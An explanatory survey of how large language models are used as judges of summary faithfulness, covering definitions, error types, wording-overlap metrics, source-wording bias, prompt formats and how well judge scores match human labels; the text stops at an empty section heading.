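# Biases of LLM judges in scoring summary faithfulness, including the preference for source wording

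## What makes a summary faithful, and how is its likeness to the source measured?

A summary is faithful if the text it summarizes, called the source, supports every statement in it. Researchers also call this property factual consistency, and they call unsupported statements hallucinations. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write far more summaries than people can check by hand. Developers and researchers therefore often show an LLM the source and the summary and ask it to rate how faithful the summary is. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

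*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-documented biases of LLM judges: position bias, where the order of two texts affects which one wins, and self-preference, where a judge favours text that it or a related model wrote. LLM judges are also suspected of scoring a summary higher for reusing the source's words, whether or not it keeps the source's meaning. Testing for this bias requires measuring faithfulness and likeness in wording separately, and faithfulness is much harder to measure.

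### Truth, completeness and fluency

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, even if the source is wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that says "water is odorless" is unfaithful, although the statement is true, and a summary that repeats the passage's mistake is faithful.

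This is a practical problem, because good human writers add details that aren't in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. In 76.9% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, all three annotators marked at least one word. The researchers presumed these summaries to be true. The journalists had written them as the articles' opening sentences and included details that the rest of the article lacked. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions if they were true and improved the summary, but found no consensus in the field, and there still isn't one. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.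 On a set of science news, human summaries scored below the models' average when the check used the source alone, and recovered when it drew on outside knowledge.

Completeness is also separate from faithfulness, so a summary that leaves out half the source can still be perfectly faithful. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) had professional linguists rate summaries of interviews and council meetings separately for consistency, completeness and relevance. Other definitions make completeness part of faithfulness. *Trust but Verify*, a survey of evaluation methods by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), defines faithfulness as direct support from the source "without adding, omitting, or contradicting information". Taken literally, this definition would rule out every summary, because summaries are meant to omit information.

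An automatic similarity score can also be low for a faithful summary that omits details. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes FOF-80M, a model that rates how closely two texts match in their facts. Experts gave one summary of a football article 5 out of 5 for consistency. FOF-80M rated its similarity to the article at 0.45, against 0.91 from the model it was built on, because the article contained details that the summary lacked. In FOF-80M's training data, matching texts always kept all the facts.

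Summaries can also rank differently on fluency and faithfulness. In the study by Liu and colleagues, annotators using five-point scales rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points above the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points below those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. A single rating for overall quality would mix the two results.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

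Most classifications of error start from Maynez and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic errors, which misuse material in the source, and extrinsic errors, which add material that is not in it. In one of their examples, the source article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A system's summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not indicate that he had held it, so the error is intrinsic. Another summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article does not give that date, so the addition is extrinsic. Later authors, including Bao and colleagues, use "intrinsic" more narrowly, for statements that the source contradicts.

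*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) divides errors more finely, separating those inside a single statement from those in the links between statements, such as cause or order in time, and from content that nobody could verify from the article. *TofuEval* also has a finer list, and some of its error types depend on very little text. In one source, a ruling *could* allow students to graduate, but according to the summary a judge *has* allowed them to. In another, three carmakers planned to cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs, but the summary gave the total as 300,000.

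A summary is usually counted as unfaithful if even one of its sentences is unsupported, but human annotators do not seem to apply this rule consistently. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) ran five open-weight judges, the largest of them Qwen3-32B, on single sentences from four collections of human-labelled summaries. They then tested whether the human label for the whole summary behaved more like the lowest sentence verdict, as the rule would imply, or more like the average. The average fitted better for all five judges on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. A human label of "faithful" may therefore mean "mostly faithful", which matters for any study that uses such labels as its standard.

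### Disputed cases

Annotators disagree most about inference, or how far a summary may go beyond the source's explicit statements before it counts as adding to them. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this with formal definitions. In their notation, $D$ is the source, $E$ is outside knowledge about the world, and $s$ is a sentence of the summary; $D \vDash s$ means that $s$ follows logically from $D$. They labelled 2,044 sentences written by various models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

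| Category | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, and the source states an equivalent of each event, relation and state in $s$ | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, but the source leaves part of $s$ unstated | 13% |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | about 3% |
| Fabricated | neither $s$ nor $\neg s$ follows from $D$, and $s$ does not follow from $D$ and $E$ together | 12% |
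| Out-Dependent | $s$ does not follow from $D$ alone, but does from $D$ and $E$ together | 9% |
| Ambiguous | different readings of $s$ belong in different categories | under 1% |

Out-Dependent sentences are the hard ones to judge. For example, a source says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan will call that a paraphrase, but someone who doesn't know that Masters winners receive a green jacket will call it unsupported.

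How strictly an evaluator defines faithfulness can change the verdict on a large share of summaries. In October 2026, Asgari and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge on news summaries and answers to questions, all of which human annotators had called faithful. The model passed 81% of these texts when asked for a free-form verdict, but 41% when each text had to pass all of ten yes-or-no checks. About half of the answers failed a single check, which ruled out inferences and generalisations that the source does not directly support.

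Omitted qualifications are harder to classify, because they can count as failures of faithfulness or of completeness. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways a summary can widen a finding: turning a result about a stated share of patients into one about patients in general, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. They judged summaries against the original text and did not ask whether the wider claim might be justified on other grounds. By the logical test above, a widened claim is unfaithful, because a result in one sample does not imply the same result everywhere.

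But a summary can also mislead by dropping a qualification without widening the claim. Suppose the source sentence is "Tenants may not sublet the flat without written consent from the landlord" and the summary leaves out "written". The shorter sentence passes a strict test of support, because a tenant with no consent at all has no written consent either. Yet a tenant who reads it could reasonably conclude that spoken consent is enough. In a study of news previews, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), missing background and conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading cases.

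Changes in specificity work similarly. A summary can faithfully change "a spaniel bit a postman" to "a dog bit a postman", but not the reverse. In a prohibition, the safe direction is reversed, because "no dogs" implies "no spaniels" but not "no animals".

Schemes for judging faithfulness also disagree about reported speech, so the same sentence could pass under one and fail under another. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for summaries of dialogue, treats it as an error to present a speaker's claim as a fact, and *TofuEval* has a similar category. The guidelines of Ding and colleagues treat quotations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state their contents with confidence.

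Some summaries have no single correct verdict. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) defines an ambiguous summary as one with several correct readings that lead to different verdicts. Ding and colleagues give the example of a factory "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007, so the sentence is unsupported if the reader attaches the year to the relocation. Bao and colleagues gave their annotators two extra labels for grey areas, "benign" for harmless additions and "questionable" for cases on which people differ. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.748 for the clear categories. It fell to 0.58 in a three-way classification that counted benign cases as consistent and kept questionable ones separate.

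### Automatic metrics before LLM judges

Automatic checking is older than LLM judges. ROUGE, long the standard metric, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a human, and BERTScore compares the same two texts word by word for similarity of meaning. Entailment metrics use a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source, and compare the answers. Maynez and colleagues measured how well early versions of all these metrics correlated with human judgements of faithfulness. The correlation was 0.431 for entailment, 0.197 for ROUGE-1 (single words), 0.190 for BERTScore and 0.044 for question answering. They also noted that a system could score well on entailment just by copying the source's first sentence, which always follows from the source.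 Question-answering metrics later improved considerably, and Lamsiyah and colleagues still rated them the most effective tools in 2025, though slow and dependent on the quality of the questions. They also found that entailment models tended to penalise paraphrases unlike anything in their training data.

Prompted LLMs need no special training data, and an evaluator can define faithfulness for them in ordinary words. In tests that Tang and colleagues published in 2024, specialised metrics beat every LLM judge except GPT-4. By October 2025 a prompted LLM was ahead, at least on the sentences that Ding and colleagues had labelled. Prompted GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences, so guessing scores 50%), compared with 60.8% for MiniCheck 7B, a model trained for this kind of checking, and 46.8% for InFusE, an entailment method.

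### Coverage and density

Likeness in wording is easier to measure than faithfulness. An extractive summary copies text from the source, and an abstractive one restates the source in new words. Most real summaries fall in between. The usual measures of how extractive a summary is come from the paper that introduced *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news summaries (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018).

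Their procedure starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run of words from that point that also occurs, in the same order, in the source. It records the run as a copied fragment and moves on to the word after it. If nothing matches, it counts the word as new and moves on by one. With $F(D,S)$ for the set of fragments that summary $S$ shares with source $D$, $|f|$ for the number of words in a fragment and $|S|$ for the number of words in the summary,

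$$\text{coverage}(D,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F(D,S)} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density}(D,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F(D,S)} |f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in fragments copied from the source. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the number of words in the summary, so it rises with long copied passages. If a ten-word summary copies seven words from the source, its coverage is 0.7 however those words are arranged. Its density is also 0.7 if the words are scattered singly, but 4.9 if they form one run.

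Neither number measures meaning, as the rule on subletting shows. The source is again "Tenants may not sublet the flat without written consent from the landlord." Summary A drops the word "not": "Tenants may sublet the flat without written consent from the landlord." Summary B is "Renters need the owner's permission in writing before subletting."

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 11 | 9 |
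| Copied fragments | "Tenants may" (2 words) and "sublet … landlord" (9 words) | "the" (1 word) |
| Coverage | 11/11 = 1.00 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Density | (2² + 9²)/11 = 85/11 = 7.7 | 1²/9 = 0.11 |
| Faithful? | No | Yes |

Summary A has the highest possible coverage but reverses the rule. Summary B keeps the rule, though the only word it shares with it is "the". B is faithful on an ordinary reading, although a lawyer might object that a landlord is not always the owner. A's density is below the 12 that an exact copy of the source would score, but density doesn't measure how the missing word affects the meaning. Leaving out "written" instead of "not" lowers density further, to 5.9, even though it changes the meaning much less.

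The measures also count only exact word matches, so "writing" does not match "written", and a perfect synonym counts the same as an invented word. Density depends on summary length too. An exact copy of $n$ words has a density of $n$, so comparing densities across summaries of very different lengths can mislead.

### Source-wording bias

Source-wording bias is a judge's tendency to score the more closely worded of two equally faithful summaries higher. If $J(D,S)$ is the judge's score for summary $S$ of source $D$, the bias is the average of

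$$J(D, S_{\text{close}}) - J(D, S_{\text{far}})$$

over pairs in which both summaries are equally faithful and $S_{\text{close}}$ shares more wording with the source. A judge without the bias averages zero.

A judge's preference for source wording has to be measured among equally faithful summaries, because even a judge that never makes a mistake can produce a positive correlation between coverage and its scores. Suppose 45 of 50 closely worded summaries are faithful, and 35 of 50 freely worded ones are. A perfect judge passes 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, so the correlation between close wording and a pass is 0.25 even though the judge has no bias. This imbalance is realistic, since *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained to copy more also wrote summaries that people more often called faithful.

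The subletting pair fails the condition in another way, because its summaries differ in faithfulness as well as in wording. A judge that prefers Summary A to Summary B has made a bad mistake, and close wording may be the reason, but we can't confirm that from this pair. A cleaner test would compare Summary B with the source sentence copied in full. Both are faithful, but their densities are 0.11 and 12, so any consistent gap between their scores must come from something other than faithfulness.

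## How does a prompted language model produce a faithfulness score?

To get a score $J(D,S)$ from an LLM judge, the evaluator inserts the source and the summary into a template with an instruction. The model writes a reply, and a short program extracts a number or a label from it. The evaluator's choices at each step can change the score even if the summary stays the same.

### From prompt to number

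*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical template for rating summaries from 1 to 5. The template describes the model as an expert evaluator, defines consistency as "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source", and lists three steps: read the source, compare the summary with it, and assign a score. The source and summary follow, and the template ends with a blank form for the model to complete with a digit.

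An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At the end of this form, nearly all the probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5. The software can take the most likely digit or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely digit, and higher values give more variety. When Subasic and colleagues ran the same prompts five times, agreement between the runs was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), compared with 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

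Sometimes the judge sees only part of the source. Wu, Iso and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs*, picked out relevant sentences from long documents and showed only those to GPT-4, which in the version they had could read about 8,000 tokens. For summaries of government reports, the correlation between GPT-4's consistency ratings and human ones rose from 0.33 with the full document to 0.62 with the best selection. The 0.62 is the best result from many settings, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat, but shorter inputs helped on all four of their datasets.

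The most consistently successful method selected the source sentences that shared the most words with the summary. Word overlap therefore determines what the judge reads. If a summary says "renters" and "owner" where the source says "tenants" and "landlord", this method can miss the supporting sentence, and even a perfect judge would then call the summary unsupported.

### Ratings of the whole summary

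Suppose the source is: "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library in June. Two members opposed the closure. The library's 14 staff may move to other branches." The summary is: "The council voted to close the Elm Street library in June. Two members opposed the plan. The library's 14 staff will move to other branches." One word is wrong, because the source says "may" and not "will". A judge that notices the error could return any of these results, depending on the format:

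| Format | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No | Where the error is and how serious it is |
| Scale of 1 to 5 | Perhaps 3 or 4 | Where the error is |
| Pairwise comparison | A win against any worse summary | Whether either summary is faithful |
| Sentence by sentence | 2 of 3, or 0.67 | How much of the third sentence is wrong |
| Claim by claim | 4 of 5, or 0.80 | How the claims fit together |

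A yes-or-no question fits the definition of faithfulness best, since one unsupported statement is enough for a "no". But a summary with one wrong word gets the same "no" as one that is entirely invented.

Scales are meant to capture severity, but they work only if the levels are clear, and often they aren't. One of the five consistency prompts used by Subasic and colleagues reserves 4 for "minor inaccuracies" and 1 for a summary that "contains hallucinations", yet a single invented date fits both descriptions. Scales of 1 to 10 have even more levels to define, and evaluators often use them for overall quality. The 1-to-10 prompt in the same study, used for answers from an AI assistant, combines helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail in one rating. An answer can therefore lose points for accuracy and regain them for detail without the final number showing it.

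In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two summaries and picks the more faithful one. This can reveal small differences that a coarse scale would miss. However, the judge must choose between two faithful summaries unless the prompt allows a tie, and a bad summary can win against a worse one. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, chose not to use comparisons to train their judges because they considered a summary either faithful or not. The forced choice is useful for measuring source-wording bias because it shows which of two equally faithful summaries the judge prefers.

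### G-Eval's weighted score

Whole-number scores produce many ties. G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues published in 2023, breaks them by using the probabilities behind the digit. The prompt gives the task and the criterion, the model itself writes a list of evaluation steps, and those steps become part of the prompt for every summary. The score is then the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one:

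$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p(i) \times i$$

Here $p(i)$ is the probability of rating $i$. If the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 are 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, the score is

$$0 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 3 + 0.30 \times 4 + 0.50 \times 5 = 4.25$$

A judge that reported only its most likely rating would give this summary a 5. It would also give a 5 to a summary with a probability of 0.95 on 5 and 0.05 on 4, which G-Eval scores at 4.95. The finer scale matters for faithfulness, where G-Eval's ratings tend to be near-perfect, and it could reveal a preference for source wording too small to change the most likely rating.

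The average loses information. A probability of 0.1875 on 1 and 0.8125 on 5 also gives 4.25, although this judge splits its probability between the lowest and highest scores and the first one put most of it on 4 and 5. The formula also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the prompt doesn't guarantee.

OpenAI did not release GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues estimated them by asking for each rating 20 times. In the worked case, 20 replies might contain one 2, three 3s, six 4s and ten 5s, which again average 4.25. The average would vary between sets of 20 replies, with a standard error of about 0.2 for these probabilities, so a gap of 0.1 between two such summaries could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues avoided the repetition by taking one deterministic rating from GPT-4, but this produced more ties.

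### Reasoning before the verdict

Many prompts ask the judge to explain itself. The order matters, because a model writes from left to right and an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence it. The prompt of Alfano and colleagues asks for a reason and then an error category. Other prompts ask for the label first, and the "reason" they collect is then a justification of a decision already on the page. (Recent models that reason privately before replying are a partial exception.)

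Asking a judge to reason before it gives a score may not help much. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. On news summaries in eight languages, the judge's balanced accuracy averaged 70.1% with a plain prompt and 70.2% with an instruction to reason first. On answers to questions in four languages, the same instruction lowered it from 76.7% to 74.9%. Giving the judge the guidelines that human annotators had used worked slightly better than either prompt, at 71.6% on the summaries and 78.0% on the answers.

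Reasoning before scoring also makes G-Eval's probability weighting less useful. Once a model has written that a summary deserves a 4, it assigns almost all the probability to 4, so the weighted score hardly differs from the unweighted one. The evaluator would have to sample several complete replies to recover the spread of scores.

### Sentence by sentence

FineSurE, which Song, Su and colleagues published in 2024, has the judge check each sentence of the summary for errors. The prompt defines several types of error, and the judge has to name the type and explain its choice. The faithfulness score is the proportion of sentences without errors. An evaluator can therefore see which sentences failed and check the stated reasons against the source, which isn't possible with only an overall rating such as 3 out of 5.

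Alfano and colleagues based their judge on FineSurE but showed it one summary sentence at a time, and found that this helped. Their prompt offers nine categories: no error, information from outside the text, a wrong entity, a wrong predicate, wrong circumstances such as place or time, ungrammatical text, a pronoun with the wrong antecedent, a wrong link between statements, and other errors. The pronoun and link categories are hard to apply when the judge sees only one sentence. A judge that sees only "She resigned in May" can't tell whether the previous sentence of the summary was about the right woman. It also can't tell whether the summary puts two events in the wrong order if each has its own sentence.

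The library error is also hard to categorize, because changing "may" to "will" could be a wrong predicate or a wrong circumstance. When Alfano and colleagues had a model write false sentences for training, their instructions listed modality, the difference between "may" and "will", among the circumstances it could alter. The judge's definition mentions only examples like location and time. A good judge would still detect the error, but the category it reports may not mean much.

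Sentence scores are also coarse for short summaries, since a two-sentence summary can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, compared G-Eval with FineSurE and found that neither was better overall. FineSurE's faithfulness scores correlated better with human labels on English interviews (0.78 against 0.66), while G-Eval's correlated better on English booking conversations (0.75 against 0.64). These figures average the results of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

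### Claim by claim

A long sentence can contain six facts, one of them wrong. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by splitting a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. They designed it for biographies written by language models and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the reference text supports:

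$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

For a summary, the model checks each claim against the source instead of Wikipedia. The library summary might be split into five claims: the council voted to close the Elm Street library; the closure is in June; two members opposed it; the library has 14 staff; the staff will move to other branches. The source supports all of these except the last.

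The score depends on how finely the model splits the summary into claims. If it also lists "Elm Street has a library" and "the council held a vote", the score rises from 4/5 to 6/7, or 0.86, though the summary hasn't changed. A serious error also lowers the score less in a long, detailed summary, which contains many claims that are easy to get right. An evaluator can prevent this by failing the whole summary if any claim fails, but then a single badly split claim can cause a faithful summary to fail.

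Splitting can also change the meaning. Suppose a summary correctly says that the staff may move, and the splitter writes "the staff are moving". The judge will reject a claim that the summary never made. Splitting can also hide errors. If a summary wrongly says that the library closed *because* two members opposed the plan, the splitter may list the closure and the opposition as separate claims, both of which are true. SAFE, a successor to FActScore from Google DeepMind (2024), rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. This resolves stray pronouns, but the model may alter the text again as it rewrites. ACUEval (Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies claim checking to summaries.

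Because the splitter rephrases the summary, the judge no longer compares the source with the summary's exact wording. This might reduce the bias toward source wording if the splitter turns free paraphrases into plain statements, but would leave the bias unchanged if the splitter copies the summary's phrases.

### Breaking faithfulness into questions

In March 2026, Sheth and colleagues divided the faithfulness criterion into parts instead of dividing the summary. They wanted to build a judge from English examples and use it in languages for which they had no labelled examples. An LLM reads a description of the task and lists general concepts, such as accuracy, attribution and hallucination. It then writes one or more questions about each concept. The questions are in English and are the same for every text and language. The judge answers each question about a text with a score from 1 to 10,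 and the method averages the scores within each concept. A small neural network, trained on English texts with human labels, uses those averages to classify the text as faithful or unfaithful.

With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the method reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.9% on the news summaries, compared with 72.0% for the next-best method, a checklist method called RocketEval. On the question-answering data, the figures were 81.6% and 78.1%. The method ranked first or tied for first in 11 of 12 single-language tests. The exception was Burmese, where it scored 67.7%, below the plain prompt's 70.2%. Sheth and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on too little Burmese to answer the questions well.

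Part of the gain may come from the neural network learning how strict annotators are, rather than from better questions, because the network was trained on human labels and the plain prompt was not. If English annotators tended to pass texts that stayed close to the source's wording, the network could learn that tendency too. The questions also don't locate errors, so an evaluator who sees a low score for "attribution" knows what kind of problem to look for but not which sentence to check.

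### What the instructions say about wording

Whatever the format, the prompt must define what counts as a mismatch, and prompts differ in how much rewording they allow. Min and colleagues are unusually explicit about this. For their dataset, MSumBench, they had three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debate each sentence before human annotators labelled it. One copy had to assume the sentence was faithful, and another had to assume it was unfaithful. The third, the Adjudicator, weighed their arguments and wrote a report with a provisional label.

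The Adjudicator's instructions say that a summary need not use the source's exact wording if it preserves the meaning. A faithful sentence may also:

- paraphrase the source
- leave out details
- use broader or more specific terms
- combine information from different parts of the source
- draw reasonable conclusions or generalizations, if the original meaning explicitly supports them

The researchers added these rules to stop the judge from treating correct paraphrases as errors. A separate prompt for checking whether a summary includes each key fact also does not require exact wording, but "the complete and explicit meaning must match".

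Some of the permissions are broad enough that a judge applying them loosely could accept a summary that changes "a dog" to "a spaniel" or states a scientific finding more broadly than the source does.

Alfano and colleagues use a stricter prompt, in which a sentence has no error if it "aligns explicitly with the content of the text and is faithful to it". The prompt contains nothing about paraphrase. A judge that took "explicitly" literally would reject the sentences that Ding and colleagues called implicitly supported. It might also mark down unusual paraphrases, in which case the instructions would have caused the apparent preference for source wording. Neither team tested its prompt with and without the language about wording, so the size of this effect is unknown.

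Instructions to a model can also affect the human labels that researchers later use to test judges. MSumBench's annotators saw both sets of arguments, along with the Adjudicator's report and provisional label. Annotators for UniSumEval, an earlier dataset, saw a single LLM verdict. When Min and colleagues had two experts recheck a sample of the UniSumEval labels, 95% of the annotators' mistakes matched that verdict. The experts found the MSumBench labels more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 80.1% for UniSumEval. Seeing both sets of arguments probably helped, although the two samples contained different summaries.

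### Rephrasing the prompt

A judge's score should not depend on whether the prompt says "assess" or "evaluate". In October 2026 Subasic and colleagues tested whether it does with five judge models: GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B. They took existing prompts for judging dialogue, answers and summaries, had Claude 3 Opus write four rephrasings of each, and asked people to confirm that the task was unchanged. They tested 33 combinations of dataset and criterion with each of the five models and five prompt versions, for a total of 825 conditions.

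Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated to 0.24 across the rephrasings, according to the paper's text, although its table of results by task averages 0.40. Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The table has no row for summaries, but the task closest to faithfulness, judging whether an answer is grounded in the evidence, was also the most stable, at 0.69.

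These figures measure how often scores match, not how many points they moved. A judge that gave every summary a 5 under one prompt and a 4 under another would have very low agreement but rank the summaries identically. But when the researchers ranked four models by the quality of their output on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, the models' positions changed in 40% of comparisons between prompts. On three other datasets, the correlation with human scores differed by at most 0.02 between the original prompt and the best one. Rewording the prompt seems to change individual scores far more than averages over many texts.

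Some of the rephrasings also changed the task. One of the five consistency prompts gives the judge a reference summary as well as the source. Some groundedness prompts allow "reasonable inference" while others require "logical inference", and this difference could determine whether the judge counts Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets as six Masters wins. Part of the disagreement may therefore be a proper response to different instructions. Still, a researcher who finds source-wording bias with one prompt should check that it also appears with a few others.

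As a remedy, Subasic and colleagues propose asking all five versions and keeping a score only if more than half agree. On the three datasets with human scores, this gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a simple average. But the rule leaves out the hardest cases. On rating scales, 41% of texts had no majority score. When the researchers used the average for those texts, the result beat simple averaging on only one of the three datasets.

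To save money, they trained a small classifier to predict whether the first score would match the majority. The judge answers the other prompts only when the classifier predicts a mismatch. They estimate that this takes about two calls per text instead of five, with 86% of the full method's decisions recovered. The estimate assumes that 69% of all texts need only one call, but 69% is the classifier's success rate on texts whose first score is stable. On rating scales, only 44% of first scores matched the majority, and replacing 69% with 44% in the calculation gives about three calls per text.

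## How closely do the scores match human judgement?

An LLM judge can give a summary the same score every time and still be wrong, so researchers test it on summaries that people have already rated and measure how closely its ratings match theirs. They usually use balanced accuracy for verdicts of faithful or unfaithful and correlation for scores on a scale, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

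### Balanced accuracy

A judge makes a false pass when it accepts an unfaithful summary, and a false alarm when it rejects a faithful one. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, hides this difference. If 95 of 100 summaries are faithful, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate and useless. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{unfaithful summaries rejected}}{\text{all unfaithful summaries}} + \frac{\text{faithful summaries passed}}{\text{all faithful summaries}}\right)$$

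The judge that passes everything now scores 50%.

Two judges can still have the same balanced accuracy while making opposite mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with several "decision models", which choose between preset verdicts without writing text. One test used 2,675 texts from RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data written by older LLMs. Human annotators had marked unsupported or contradictory content in 943 of these texts.

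| | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity's decision model |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, as a share of unfaithful texts | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| False alarms, as a share of faithful texts | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Plain accuracy | 79% | 87% |

The choice between them depends on how common unfaithful summaries are and how serious each kind of mistake by the judge is. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 summaries, of which 50 are unfaithful. At these rates, GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 of the 50 but also reject 274 faithful summaries, so about six in seven of its rejections would be false alarms. Perplexity's model would catch only 34 but reject just 30 faithful ones.

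A judge biased toward source wording will produce false alarms by rejecting faithful paraphrases. GPT-6 Sol rejected more than a quarter of the faithful texts even though its prompt allowed reasonable paraphrase and inference, but the error rates alone don't show how many of the rejected texts were paraphrases. Keeping only its high-confidence verdicts would still leave most of its mistakes. Across the five kinds of error that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes.

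### Correlation

Correlation measures whether the summaries that people rate highly also get high scores from the judge. If $x_i$ is the judge's score for summary $i$, $y_i$ is the human score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation is 1 if the judge's scores plotted against human scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores.

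Neither version reflects how high the scores are overall. If people rate four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1. But with a pass mark of 4, the judge passes two summaries and the people pass one.

In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) found large gaps of this kind on long documents. They tested 11 checking systems on four collections of summaries, whose sources included government reports, scientific papers and short stories. One system, the February 2025 version of GPT-4o, gave each sentence of a summary a yes or a no, and the summary's score was the share of yeses. On the DiverSumm collection, these scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human scores but a balanced accuracy of only 53.2%.

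The pass mark probably explains most of this gap. By the human labels, a summary was unfaithful if it had even one bad sentence, whereas Zhong and Litman set the systems' pass mark at 0.5. A perfect judge would therefore give a ten-sentence summary with two bad sentences 0.8, and it would pass. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a pass mark, supports this explanation. It is the chance that a random faithful summary outscores a random unfaithful one. GPT-4o's AUC was 82.5%, which suggests that it ranked the summaries roughly correctly and that the pass mark was in the wrong place.

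A system can rank first on one of the two statistics and last on the other. On LongEval, a collection of 80 summaries with many errors, the 7B version of MiniCheck had the highest correlation of all 11 systems (0.94) and the lowest balanced accuracy (68.7%). InFusE, the entailment method, had the lowest correlation (0.72) and tied for the highest balanced accuracy (84.7%).

Correlation also depends on who wrote the summaries. Zhong and Litman split another collection, UniSumEval, by the type of model that had produced them:

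| Summaries written by | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Models older than LLMs | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Open-weight LLMs | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Zhong and Litman attribute the drop to subtler errors in the newer summaries. Part of the drop may be statistical. If nearly every summary has few errors, the human scores hardly vary, and the correlation falls even if the judge is as accurate as before. In either case, a good correlation on old summaries is weak evidence that the judge will work on new ones.

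False alarms were common here too. People had marked errors in 392 of UniSumEval's 5,299 sentences. Three checkers that Zhong and Litman examined in detail each flagged more than 900, and people had called over three quarters of the flagged sentences consistent.

### Score ceilings

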